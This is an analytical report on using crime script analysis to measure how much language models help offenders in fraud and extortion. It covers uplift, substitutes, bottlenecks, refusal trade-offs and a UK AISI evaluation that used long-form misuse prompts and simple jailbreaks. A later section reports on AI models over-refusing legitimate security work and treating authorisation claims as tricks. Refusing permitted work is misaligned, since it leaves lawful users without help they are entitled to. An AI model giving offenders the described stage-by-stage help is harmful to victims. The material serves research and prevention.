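# Where language models help offenders: crime script analysis of fraud, grooming and extortion

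## Crime scripts and the prevention of crime by changing situations

Crime script analysis describes how offenders carry out a particular type of crime. The analyst lists the actions in order, from preparation to aftermath, and notes which people, tools and conditions each action needs. Researchers and investigators then search this list, called a crime script, for steps where someone could interfere. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write, translate, converse and sort documents, and a fraud or extortion may require any of these at some step. Uplift is how much better an offender does with a model than with the best alternative, and it depends on the step.

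Crime script analysis belongs to environmental criminology, which studies criminal events and their settings. Traditional criminologists mostly asked why some people become offenders, while environmental criminologists ask why a crime happened at a particular place and time, and in a particular way. Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson put forward in 1979, holds that a crime requires a motivated offender to meet a suitable target where no capable guardian is present. According to the rational choice perspective, offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, though with limited knowledge and little time. If both ideas are roughly right, changing the setting can prevent a crime without changing the offender or even knowing who the offender is, which is the basis of situational crime prevention.

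### Cornish's script

Designers of preventive measures need to know how a crime works to change its setting well, but in the early 1990s they often knew only parts of the process. They tended to concentrate on the moments they understood, such as the choice of a target. In 1994 the criminologist Derek Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, proposed a remedy from cognitive science. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had suggested that people store their knowledge of routine events as scripts. In their favourite example, a restaurant customer enters, waits for a table, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. Each step makes the next one possible and, as in a play, has its own roles, props and location.

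Cornish argued that crimes share a common structure. His general template, the "universal script", covers, in order, preparation, entry to the setting, the wait for suitable conditions, the actions that lead up to the crime, the crime itself, its aftermath and the exit. Cornish called these parts scenes; later authors call them stages, phases or steps. The template is useful partly because it shows what information is missing, as it did when Cornish fitted existing research on car theft into it. An analyst who only retells what offenders volunteer may never notice that none of them mentioned preparation.

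Scripts also come at different levels of detail. A restaurant script has a fast-food track and a cafeteria track, and a robbery script has a track for muggings on the subway. Cornish wanted analysts to start from specific instances and generalise slowly, because the details that matter for prevention are the first to be lost. For example, making stolen cars harder to resell would hinder a thief who exports them but not a joyrider.

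His most useful device for thinking about new technology is what he called the script permutator. He took "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, and divided it into theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If offenders have just two ways of doing each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible routes. Not all of them work, and in practice offenders settle on a few tried combinations, but they can turn to others when a favourite route closes. A language model gives offenders one more way of carrying out certain stages.

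Cornish stressed that offenders, unlike diners, work in hostile surroundings, so their scripts grow as they find ways around obstacles. They can even use preventive measures to their advantage. Cornish repeats the crime-prevention researcher Paul Ekblom's observation that pickpockets watched passengers read posters warning of pickpockets, because the passengers then patted the pockets that held their wallets.

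### How analysts build a script

In *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, a review for the Australian Institute of Criminology, Leclerc and Morgenthaler write that offenders are probably the best source for a crime script because they perform most of the actions. Few offenders are willing to talk, however, so researchers usually work from what others have recorded. In one of the 19 studies reviewed, a team read 13 forums where criminals traded stolen data. Another team collected stories that victims of text-message fraud in South Korea had posted online. A Dutch researcher studied a single phishing case using phone taps and interviews with the police team.

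The review's clearest example is also phishing, the use of messages that pose as coming from a trusted organisation to obtain personal data. The Dutch criminologists Loggen and Leukfeldt published a ten-stage script of it in 2022. The offenders form a group, then acquire the materials and services they need. They prepare either to steal bank cards or to recruit money mules, people whose bank accounts will receive the stolen money. They contact potential victims and collect personal information. Next they obtain the victim's card or a verification code, usually getting the code by phoning the victim and posing as a bank employee. They withdraw the money or transfer it to the mules, empty the mules' accounts, resell any goods they bought, and spend the proceeds. The card and mule tracks share their opening, middle and final stages.

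About three of those ten stages involve communication with the victim. The rest concern accomplices, accounts, cards and cash. Leclerc and Morgenthaler similarly found three recurring elements across the kinds of fraud they reviewed, including romance scams and investment fraud: communication with the victim, the recruitment of "enablers" such as malware developers or corrupt bank staff, and the use of money mules. A language model is most directly relevant to the first. It may help a group advertise for mules, but it cannot supply a bank account in somebody else's name, and without one the bank or the police could trace the money directly to the core members.

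Leclerc and Morgenthaler searched the literature in November and December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, and later added two recent studies. Their scripts therefore mostly describe how internet fraud worked without language models. This makes them a reasonable baseline for asking what a model changes, but they don't reliably show what offenders do now.

*Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* (Madarie, Weulen Kranenbarg and de Poot, 2024) describes in unusual detail how interviews are turned into a crime script. The researchers interviewed twelve experts at a Dutch cybersecurity company, for 75 minutes on average, about how thieves steal data from organisations. They transcribed the interviews, labelled passages by topic, grouped the labels into themes and looked for sequences of actions. They used those sequences to write a narrative, then drew a diagram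 showing who does what, in which order, and under what condition an offender takes one path rather than another.

The content of a crime script depends partly on who supplies the information. Madarie and colleagues' phishing script contained a great deal about victims' data and very little about offenders' data. They attributed this to having asked security experts, who spend their days examining victims' systems. Court files cover only offenders whom the police caught and prosecutors charged, so the most competent may be missing. A victim's account usually starts at first contact, when much of the preparation is over. Cornish had already raised the problem of sampling and recommended also asking about failed and abandoned attempts, because these show where a crime is difficult. Leclerc and Morgenthaler advise rebuilding the script of a complex fraud from several kinds of data and revising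 it as methods change.

Crime script analysis takes a lot of labour, and researchers have tried to automate some of it. One team worked with 4,554 reports that members of the public had posted on Scam Alert, a Singaporean website. The team first looked for reports describing the same method, testing this with a sample description of a scam in which callers posed as the High Court. When the team counted shared noun phrases, the eight closest matches all concerned that scam. A more complex method, which represented each report's meaning as a list of numbers, got two out of eight. The team then extracted the most distinctive phrases and arranged them by their usual position in the reports to make a rough draft of a script. This assumes that people recount events in the order they happened. Phrase-matching also seemed to work less well for romance scams, where names, platforms and stories vary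 more.

Newer systems use language models for the same purpose. *BEACON* (2025) trained a model for police investigators that reads a victim's narrative and labels both the psychological pressure and the operational stage. It learned only from publicly available narratives, and its developers expect better results from police records. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) trained on partial dialogues, each paired with a label (scam or not), the scammer's likely next utterance and an explanation of the intent. It uses the script to predict what comes next, so a warning could come before the payment stage.

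### Where scripts mislead

As Cornish noted, the scenes in a crime script do not follow a fixed order, although a numbered list can suggest that they do. A fraudster who gets no answer goes back to an earlier stage, and a group may recruit mules while it is already contacting victims. Madarie and colleagues therefore borrow a notation from software engineering that has symbols for decisions, loops, parallel actions and points where the next step is unknown. Parallel actions matter for prevention because blocking either of two tasks is enough when an offender must finish both before the next stage can begin.

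A harder problem to fix is that two analysts may divide the same crime differently. Madarie and colleagues counted nine categories in Cornish's framework but only three in some of the cybercrime scripts they examined. One research group grouped eight "stages" into two "phases", while another grouped six "phases" into four "stages". The distinction between props and locations, which is obvious in a subway, is less clear online, where the messaging application Telegram is both a tool and the place where offenders meet each other and their victims. Madarie and colleagues propose sorting the elements of a script into layers instead: people, data, software, physical devices and physical places.

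Their proposal has not yet been tested, and it doesn't specify how detailed a script should be. Researchers also have no agreed procedure for writing scripts. Dehghanniri and Borrion, who study scripting methods at University College London, found no publication that described all the activities involved. In an earlier paper, Borrion complained that confidence in a script rests "almost entirely" on the analyst's credibility. *Rewriting the Script*, a critique of the whole approach, argues that the concept Cornish imported is unclear and too narrow for what researchers now do with it.

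A count of the stages a language model helps with, such as "four stages out of nine", is not a sound measure of how much it helps the offender, because the count depends on how the analyst divided the crime into stages. It is safer to ask what a stage accomplishes, who or what else could accomplish it, and whether the crime can go on without it.

### Five ways to change a situation

Once a script exists, prevention means matching measures to its stages. The standard catalogue of measures comes from Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*. Ronald Clarke's earlier version had 16 techniques, mostly aimed at opportunity. The psychologist Richard Wortley objected that situations also create motives, because crowding, noise or a friend's goading can bring on an unplanned offence. Cornish and Clarke thought this true of a limited range of crimes, but they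 revised the catalogue to include such motives, and it grew to 25 techniques in five groups. The examples in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a summary table for police and planners, are largely physical, such as steering locks, anti-robbery screens and unmarked bullion trucks, but all five groups have counterparts online.

One way to prevent crime is to increase the effort it takes. For example, if a bank restricts which customer records its employees may open, a fraud group has more trouble buying victims' details from them.

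*Increase the risks.* This strategy makes offenders more likely to be caught. For example, governments could require victims of ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, to report the attack and share what they know with the authorities. Situational measures don't try to change sentencing because, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40* explains, offenders can do little about their punishment once caught but can do a lot to avoid being caught.

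*Reduce the rewards.* Free decryption tools let ransomware victims recover their files, which removes one reason to pay.

Some techniques *reduce provocations*. For example, a game company might mute two quarrelling players before the quarrel turns into threats. These techniques help least against organised fraud, where offenders have a motive long before they contact the victim.

Some measures *remove excuses*. In 2009 the Australian Bankers' Association posted a warning to international students about mule scams. A student who has read it can no longer claim that lending out a bank account seemed harmless.

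The groups overlap. NSCR's *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a factsheet from a Dutch research institute, reports that criminologists have used warning banners on computer systems both to raise the perceived risk and to remove excuses. Cornish and Clarke concede that classification is often a matter of judgement, because one cue can mean different things to different offenders. They distinguish three types of offender. Predatory offenders arrive ready to offend and have few scruples, mundane offenders are only provisionally ready, and provoked offenders are moved to offend by the situation. An internet fraud probably involves at least two of these types. The organisers look predatory, while many mules look mundane, and an appeal to conscience that would fail with an organiser may work on these mules.

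Most of the online examples above are proposals. Leclerc and Morgenthaler found that very few of the studies they reviewed had examined measures to investigate, detect or prevent the crimes described. The literature on internet-fraud scripts offers much better evidence of where one might intervene than of whether interventions work.

### Displacement and the spread of benefits

The most common objection to situational prevention is that offenders will go elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. Offenders may change the place, time, target, method or type of offence. Prevention can also reduce crime beyond the places it protects, an effect called diffusion of benefits. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, extra protection for some houses reduced burglary across the whole estate. One explanation, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, is that offenders hear that something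 has changed, do not know exactly where, and overestimate how far it extends.

The main evidence on whether displacement or diffusion is more common comes from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), which reviewed evaluations of situational projects. Of these, 102 evaluations allowed some check for displacement or diffusion, and together they contained 574 separate checks. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks and diffusion in 27 percent. The breakdown below, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, adds up to 572 checks rather than 574.

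| Type of move | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| To another offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| To another target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| To another method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| To another time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare displacement to other places with the project's overall result. Where crime had moved, less had moved than the project had prevented, so there was still a net reduction.

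These percentages are less precise than they look. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends the figures only as a general guide. They measure how often crime moved, but not how much of it moved. Some moves also go unnoticed. The Center gives the example of an offender who switches to internet fraud, which is harder to detect.

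The evidence on moves to another place applies least well to software, because an offender whom one chatbot turns away does not need to travel and will probably switch to another tool or method. Yet the even balance between displacement and diffusion depends heavily on those moves, which are in the first row of the table. Without them, 300 checks remain, with displacement in 84 (28 percent) and diffusion in 52 (17 percent). The review has only 49 checks on changes of method.

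Criminologists' explanations for displacement apply to language models better than the rates do. The Center's guide lists three factors: the offender's motivation, familiarity with the alternatives, and nearby opportunities. Professional offenders who want money are more likely to look for a substitute than casual ones. Offenders prefer targets and methods similar to those they know, and they commit fewer crimes while learning a new method. For a fraud group that loses access to one language model, all three factors favour displacement. The motive is money, a rival chatbot works in much the same way, and some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them privately. Someone who was experimenting idly or acting on impulse may well give up.

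Two cases in the guide are evidence against displacement, and they resemble online fraud more closely than street-corner crime does. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles cut the crimes committed there. Evaluators found no displacement in either case to the other offences they considered. However, both measures protected the point at which money changes hands, and offenders have few substitutes for that but many for a tool that writes messages.

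### Refusal and friction

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) defines refusals as mechanisms that reject harmful or problematic inputs, and safeguards as general measures for responsible use. An analysis of crime can define both terms more narrowly. A refusal is then a model declining a request, and safeguards are all the measures a developer takes against misuse, including training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts.

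In Cornish's terms, a language model's refusal withholds a prop at one stage of the crime script. In Cornish and Clarke's catalogue, refusal mainly increases the offender's effort, while monitoring and bans also increase the offender's risk. A refusal stops the crime only if the permutator, the set of alternative ways to carry out that stage, offers the offender no other option.

Friction is any added effort, expense, delay, check or risk that leaves the act possible. It can occur at any stage and need not involve a model. A bank that holds a first payment to a new recipient for a day adds friction to the transfer, whether a person or a model wrote the messages that led to it. A model's refusal also adds friction, even if the offender gets around it in ten minutes. The effect depends on how often the offender has to repeat that work. Ten minutes spent once on a text that goes to 50,000 people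 is negligible, but ten minutes for each recipient would add up to more than 8,000 hours.

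## Measuring what a model adds at each stage, and what a refusal removes

A crime script shows what an offender has to get done. To measure what a language model adds, an analyst puts costs on each stage and compares them with and without the model. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the script for one specific crime, from preparation to aftermath.
2. For each stage, record what it costs without a model in time, skill, money and exposure, meaning the risk that someone identifies or arrests the offender.
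3. Estimate how a model would change those costs.
4. Make the same estimate for the best substitute, which may be a search engine, a saved template, a hired worker or an open-weight model.
5. Find the bottleneck, the stage whose limited capacity sets how many crimes the offender can complete.
6. Work out what the offender would lose if the model refused, given the substitute and the bottleneck.

In the Dutch phishing script, phoning a victim while posing as a bank employee takes time and composure, and the police can record the caller's voice. Withdrawing the money takes minutes but puts someone in front of a camera. A language model might save the group some work on the call, but it barely helps with the withdrawal.

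No published study appears to have taken all six steps for fraud, grooming or extortion. The closest work is on cyberattacks and the release of AI models. Government researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have started at a similar point. *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes how they use advice from serious-crime experts to identify the stages at which AI could most increase an offender's success.

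### Information and labour

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers use "uplift" to mean a gain in what people can do with AI, and they care mainly about the danger it creates. Researchers who study human performance use the word for any measurable gain in output. The guidelines avoid it as a main label, partly because it presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

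Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of the company's Claude models, describes uplift both as a boost in capability and as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. Anthropic looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth. In a fraud, speed could be the number of days from first contact to payment, scale the number of victims, and depth the amount taken from each. These are useful to record, but having no AI is a different baseline from having the best substitute. A group might do far more harm with Claude than with no AI, yet lose little if Anthropic bans the group, because another model does the work nearly as well.

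It also helps to separate information uplift, which is knowledge or advice the offender would otherwise have to find, from labour uplift, which is work the model does in the offender's place, such as translating, replying or sorting data. An offender usually needs a piece of information only once, so a refusal matters only if the offender doesn't already have the information and would find it hard to get elsewhere. Offenders need labour again for every victim, so even a ban halfway through a campaign makes the rest of it harder to carry out.

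Requests for labour often look innocent. A request to translate a friendly message reads the same whoever sends it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) provide some evidence of this in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They wrote 100 neutral requests for everyday technical help that an attacker might want, and paired each with a statement of the malicious aim behind it. Three leading models of 2024 complied with 90 to 99 percent of the neutral requests, 64 to 81 percent of the statements of aim, and only 8 to 34 percent of the bluntly criminal requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. A test built from blunt requests would therefore greatly overstate how often refusals stop a careful offender. These were computing tasks, so the percentages may not apply to fraud, but a fraudster's letters and translations are probably at least as hard to tell from ordinary ones.

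### Compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential attempt to compare open-weight models with their substitutes. It defines marginal risk as the risk such a model adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Analysts using its framework first identify the threat and who would carry it out, then establish the existing risk and defences. Next they look for evidence of added risk. Finally, they assess how easily defenders could respond and which assumptions the answer depends on.

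Kapoor and colleagues scored seven published analyses of misuse against this framework and found six of them incomplete. One, on spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person), left out existing defences and offered no evidence of marginal risk. Existing defences matter because an email filter may stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. An incomplete analysis may still be correct, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but it cannot show that the model increased the risk.

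In two trial assessments in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people, because open-weight models let people without editing skills produce images of a specific person, and they saw few workable defences. The framework assesses each misuse as a whole, whereas crime script analysis can assess the marginal risk at every stage.

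Choosing the baseline is difficult. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review. Researchers can also run experiments that compare a group given an AI tool with a group limited to the internet. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that the internet-only group is no longer free of AI, since search engines now include it and participants can consult a chatbot after hours.

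The baseline can also change. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs while every comparison looks harmless. If each of ten successive models adds 5 percent to the harm possible with the one before, the total rises by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing a model only with existing models a slippery slope, especially for open-weight releases, which developers cannot withdraw.

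How much a refusal removes depends on whether other developers also refuse. Suppose three chatbots would serve a fraud group equally well. If one developer refuses, the group switches to another chatbot and loses almost nothing, so each developer could truthfully give this as a reason not to refuse. But if all three refuse, the group has to use something worse. An analyst should therefore calculate what one developer's refusal removes and, separately, what a refusal by all the comparable developers would remove.

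### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the method. A fraud group has 1,000 staff hours a month and completes 100 frauds, at ten hours each. Conversation with victims takes eight of the ten hours and everything else takes two. Researchers have put conversational work at 87 percent of the labour in romance-baiting scams, so an 80 percent share is plausible. For now, we assume that any member of staff can do any job and that there are plenty of victims.

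If a tool makes conversation s times faster, each fraud takes 2 + 8/s hours. Output, as a multiple of the old level, is then

10 / (2 + 8/s) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s).

Computer engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

| Speed of conversation (s) | Hours per fraud | Frauds per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tool) | 10 | 100 |
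| 1.5 | 7.33 | 136 |
| 2 | 6 | 167 |
| 4 | 4 | 250 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 481 |
| Conversation takes no time | 2 | 500 |

A model that doubles the speed of conversation raises output to 1.67 times the old level. However fast the conversation gets, output never exceeds five times the old level, because the other two hours remain.

Now suppose the model refuses and the group switches to a substitute, perhaps a weaker open-weight model, that makes conversation 1.5 times faster. Output falls from 167 frauds a month to 136, so the refusal prevents about 30, or 30% of what the group produced with no tool. Comparing the model with no tool would have wrongly credited the refusal with preventing 67.

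The effect of losing the better tool depends on how fast both tools are, as well as the ratio between their speeds. A model with s = 100 works twice as fast as a substitute with s = 50, but the group would complete 481 frauds with the model and 463 with the substitute. The difference is small because conversation takes hardly any time with either tool.

Much here depends on the assumption that staff can change jobs. A person who is good at chatting to victims may have no access to bank accounts, and the group may not trust that person with cash. Suppose the jobs are fixed, the conversation staff can bring 100 victims a month to the point of payment, and the people who take the money can handle exactly 100 payments a month. Doubling the speed of conversation produces 200 victims a month who are ready to pay, but the group still completes 100 frauds.

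The group may gain in other ways. It could save money by dismissing half its conversation staff, or it could choose the 100 richest victims from the 200. Choosing richer victims would increase total losses even though the number of crimes stayed the same. Counting only crimes would miss these gains, and so miss part of what a refusal removes.

The result changes again if there is some spare capacity. Suppose the people who take the money can handle 130 payments a month. The model would bring output to 130, but so would the substitute, which gets 150 victims ready to pay. A refusal would therefore prevent no crimes, even though the model is the better tool. This may hold for only a few months, because a group that saves money on conversation can spend it on recruiting more mules, and the bottleneck then moves.

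### Stages that can fail

Counting hours leaves out the chance that a stage fails. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates four quantities for each type of cyberattack, first without AI and then with it: the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does. In the paper's terms, efficacy uplift is an increase in the probability of success, and volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks. Target uplift is the ability to go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. The group in the example gained this ability by choosing whom to rob.

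An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its probability is a product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

If an attack requires three steps with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, it succeeds 9 percent of the time. Help that raises the last probability to 0.4 doubles the success rate to 18 percent, while help that makes the first step certain raises it only to 10 percent. A model that is excellent at a stage can therefore add very little if offenders rarely failed at that stage without it.

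Sometimes an offender can complete a step by either of two methods. If the methods work independently with probabilities A and B, the chance that at least one works is A + B − A × B. Suppose a method that uses a model works with probability 0.6 and an older one with probability 0.5. An offender who can try both succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. A refusal removes the first method and leaves 0.5, so the offender loses 0.3 rather than 0.6. The methods are probably not fully independent, because a victim wary enough to resist one will often resist the other, and in that case a refusal removes even less.

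The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are unreliable. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts about one ransomware scenario, and the experts differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The researchers used a language model to simulate experts for the remaining scenarios, although its estimates of quantities in the ransomware scenario had been up to 70 percent below the human ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their models are more useful for identifying the specific estimates on which people disagree.

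### Finding the bottleneck

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind estimated the resources each stage of an attack requires, in the most detailed work of this kind so far. They distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. This is close to the distinction between information and labour, though a model can also extend someone's capability by doing skilled work for them.

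Ten of Google's offensive security experts studied 13 major attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017. For each phase of an attack, they estimated how many days and how much money a moderately skilled Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI tools. They converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of the total cost. The most common bottleneck was preparing the malicious software and other tools, which appeared in nine attacks and took 36 percent of the cost on average. Gathering information about the target was the second most common, appearing in seven attacks and taking 19 percent on average.

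This definition measures expense, but an expensive stage may not be the one that limits output. In the example above, conversation took 80 percent of the hours, but when jobs were fixed, the people who handled the money limited output. A DeepMind-style costing would have flagged conversation first. The result also depends on the salary used. At $500,000 a year, almost any labour looks expensive next to equipment, but labour would be a smaller share of costs for a fraud group that pays its workers little.

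The averages also rest on few cases. For the final phase, in which attackers carry out their aim, the average was $525,000 across five attacks, but $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Rodriguez and colleagues used the costs to choose 50 tests for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which passed 11. That result is long out of date, but the costs did not depend on any model.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a bottleneck by asking what happened to crime when one stage became easier. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, can write a phishing email in seconds, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free website addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the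 email was probably not what limited phishing. If so, the loss of free addresses had a larger effect on phishing than ChatGPT did.

This evidence is only suggestive. Offenders may have been slow to adopt the new tools, as the two researchers acknowledge. Attack counts also don't measure how many people fell for each attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue more broadly that a test of capability does not measure risk, because it leaves out whether offenders would adopt the tool and how much harm would follow. In their own test of technical help, the models rarely refused the neutral requests and answered up to 55 percent of them correctly. They rated the risk as only moderate because the help sped up learning but neither allowed attacks on a much larger scale nor turned complete beginners into attackers. That rating is now more dated than their argument, since by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting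 that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations in its case studies. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned that more accurate or more automated tools would change their answer.

Police forces hold much of the information that would locate bottlenecks in fraud and extortion, including evidence from seized phones and interviews with suspects. *AI and Serious Online Crime*, published in March 2025 by CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, called for an AI Crime Taskforce within Britain's National Crime Agency. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI crime taskforce* (2025) reported that the taskforce's jobs would include mapping bottlenecks in the criminal adoption of AI. According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, the CETaS report also called for police intelligence to shape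 the tests that researchers run on models.

The bottleneck in adopting AI, such as a lack of technical skill, can differ from the bottleneck in the crime, which is whatever limits the number of victims who lose money. A gang could overcome every obstacle to using AI and still be limited by a shortage of bank accounts. The taskforce would need to map both bottlenecks, because making AI harder for criminals to adopt prevents few crimes if something else is limiting the gang.

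### When offenders rewrite the script

All these methods measure a model against a script that offenders developed without one. Offenders may instead build a new script around the model, and an analysis of the old script will not reveal it. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes the cost of each phase. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot account for risks nobody has thought of.

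Phishing shows how a model's help at one stage might change another. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley, who argued in 2012 that scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most susceptible people reply. This makes sense when every reply leads to a conversation that takes staff time. If a model can hold those conversations with little staff time, scammers no longer need the filter and can answer everybody. An analyst who measured only the time saved in writing the first email would record a trivial gain and miss the change in who becomes a victim.

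Some crimes may also be missing from the old scripts because they were never profitable. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that AI cost about one thirtieth as much as human labour for tasks both could do. At that price, a theft too small to be worth a person's time could become worth attempting.

Crime scripts can partly accommodate changes in offenders' methods. A stage described by what it accomplishes, such as "gain the victim's trust", still applies when the method changes. Some requirements also persist, such as having somewhere to receive the money. And if analysts revise scripts as new cases come in, they will probably notice a new method within months rather than years.

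A different answer is to test models broadly and treat any new ability as a warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss this as the main counterargument to their position. They agree that frameworks like theirs miss important factors, but reply that researchers cannot defend against everything and need some way to set priorities. The two approaches seem compatible, because a capability test can reveal a possibility before any offender has exploited it, and a rough script can then show what else the offender would need. Neither gives a good estimate of how often people will commit a crime that has no history.

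### The cost of refusing legitimate users

A refusal also affects people who want the same thing for a lawful purpose. A bank trainer may want an example of a scam message, and a frightened customer may paste one in to ask whether it is real. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in computer security, using 2,390 legitimate requests that students had made while defending computer systems in an American competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests, with rates ranging from 6.6 percent for an open-weight model to 19.5 percent for the model that its developer had focused most on safety.

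The models often refused to help with important work. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about securing a system against attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading activity logs. They refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2 percent of the others. They also refused 21.8 percent of requests that explained the work was authorised, but only 13.7 percent of the same requests when the researchers removed the explanation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat claims of authorisation as a trick.

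These figures probably overstate outright refusals, because the researchers also counted vague or watered-down answers, which they detected by matching phrases. The models are also old. Security work is an extreme case because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. Someone who wants a payment reminder translated should get fewer refusals.

When few of the people asking are offenders, even a low error rate can mean refusing far more legitimate requests than criminal ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests for help with messages about payments, 1,000 of them from offenders. If it refuses 90 percent of the offenders' requests and 5 percent of everyone else's, it turns down 900 requests from offenders and 49,950 from other people, or about 55 legitimate requests for each criminal one. If half of the refused offenders get the same help from a substitute, the model turns down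 111 legitimate requests for each criminal one that goes unmet.

Legitimate users have substitutes too, so most of them also lose less from a refusal than it first appears. A shopkeeper can rephrase the request or write the reminder without help. But legitimate users are less free to switch models than offenders are. An employee may be allowed to use only one approved chatbot, while a fraud group can use any model it can get, including one with its refusals removed.

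## The UK AI Security Institute's test of fourteen models on fraud

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has come closer than anyone else to testing models against a crime script. In a study published in February 2026, it divided three crimes into stages, asked fourteen models for help at every stage, and scored how useful the answers would be to an offender. The study focused mainly on information uplift. AISI's own summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, describes the models' practical help as limited.

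The study belongs to a programme on criminal misuse that was then a year old. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a February 2025 press release, announced a new team that would work with the Home Office on crimes threatening British citizens. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes the programme's early tests. Researchers sent models single questions about crime, some openly criminal and some that also had lawful uses, and a second model classified each response as substantial, insubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that these tests measured only whether models complied. A substantial answer might be wrong, or no better than a web page, and an offender would normally ask more than one question.

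### How the researchers built the test

The 2026 study uses "long-form tasks", AISI's term for sequences of prompts that follow a crime from beginning to end. The tasks cover romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which an offender poses as the head of a company. Each crime has the same six stages: planning, reconnaissance, falsification, engagement with the victim, evasion and scaling.

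The researchers wrote two prompts per stage and framed each in two ways, once with the criminal purpose made plain and once with the same need presented as innocent. The offender was someone without technical skills, someone with them, or an organised group. That makes 3 × 3 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 216 combinations. The study ran 20,088 evaluations, or 93 per combination, covering different models, different limits on how long a model could reason, and some simple jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals).

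In workshops, police and policy specialists reviewed the stages and the offender profiles, checked that the prompts resembled what offenders do, and scored sample answers to calibrate the marking scheme.

A language model scored every answer on two six-point scales. Actionability measured whether an offender could use the answer directly in a fraud. Information access measured whether the tested model found or combined relevant information better than a basic web search would. A refusal scored 1, and an answer roughly equivalent to a basic search scored 2. Answers that scored 4 or more looked ready to use or showed some specialist insight. The scoring model agreed well with human raters on actionability but less well on information access, so the information access results are less reliable.

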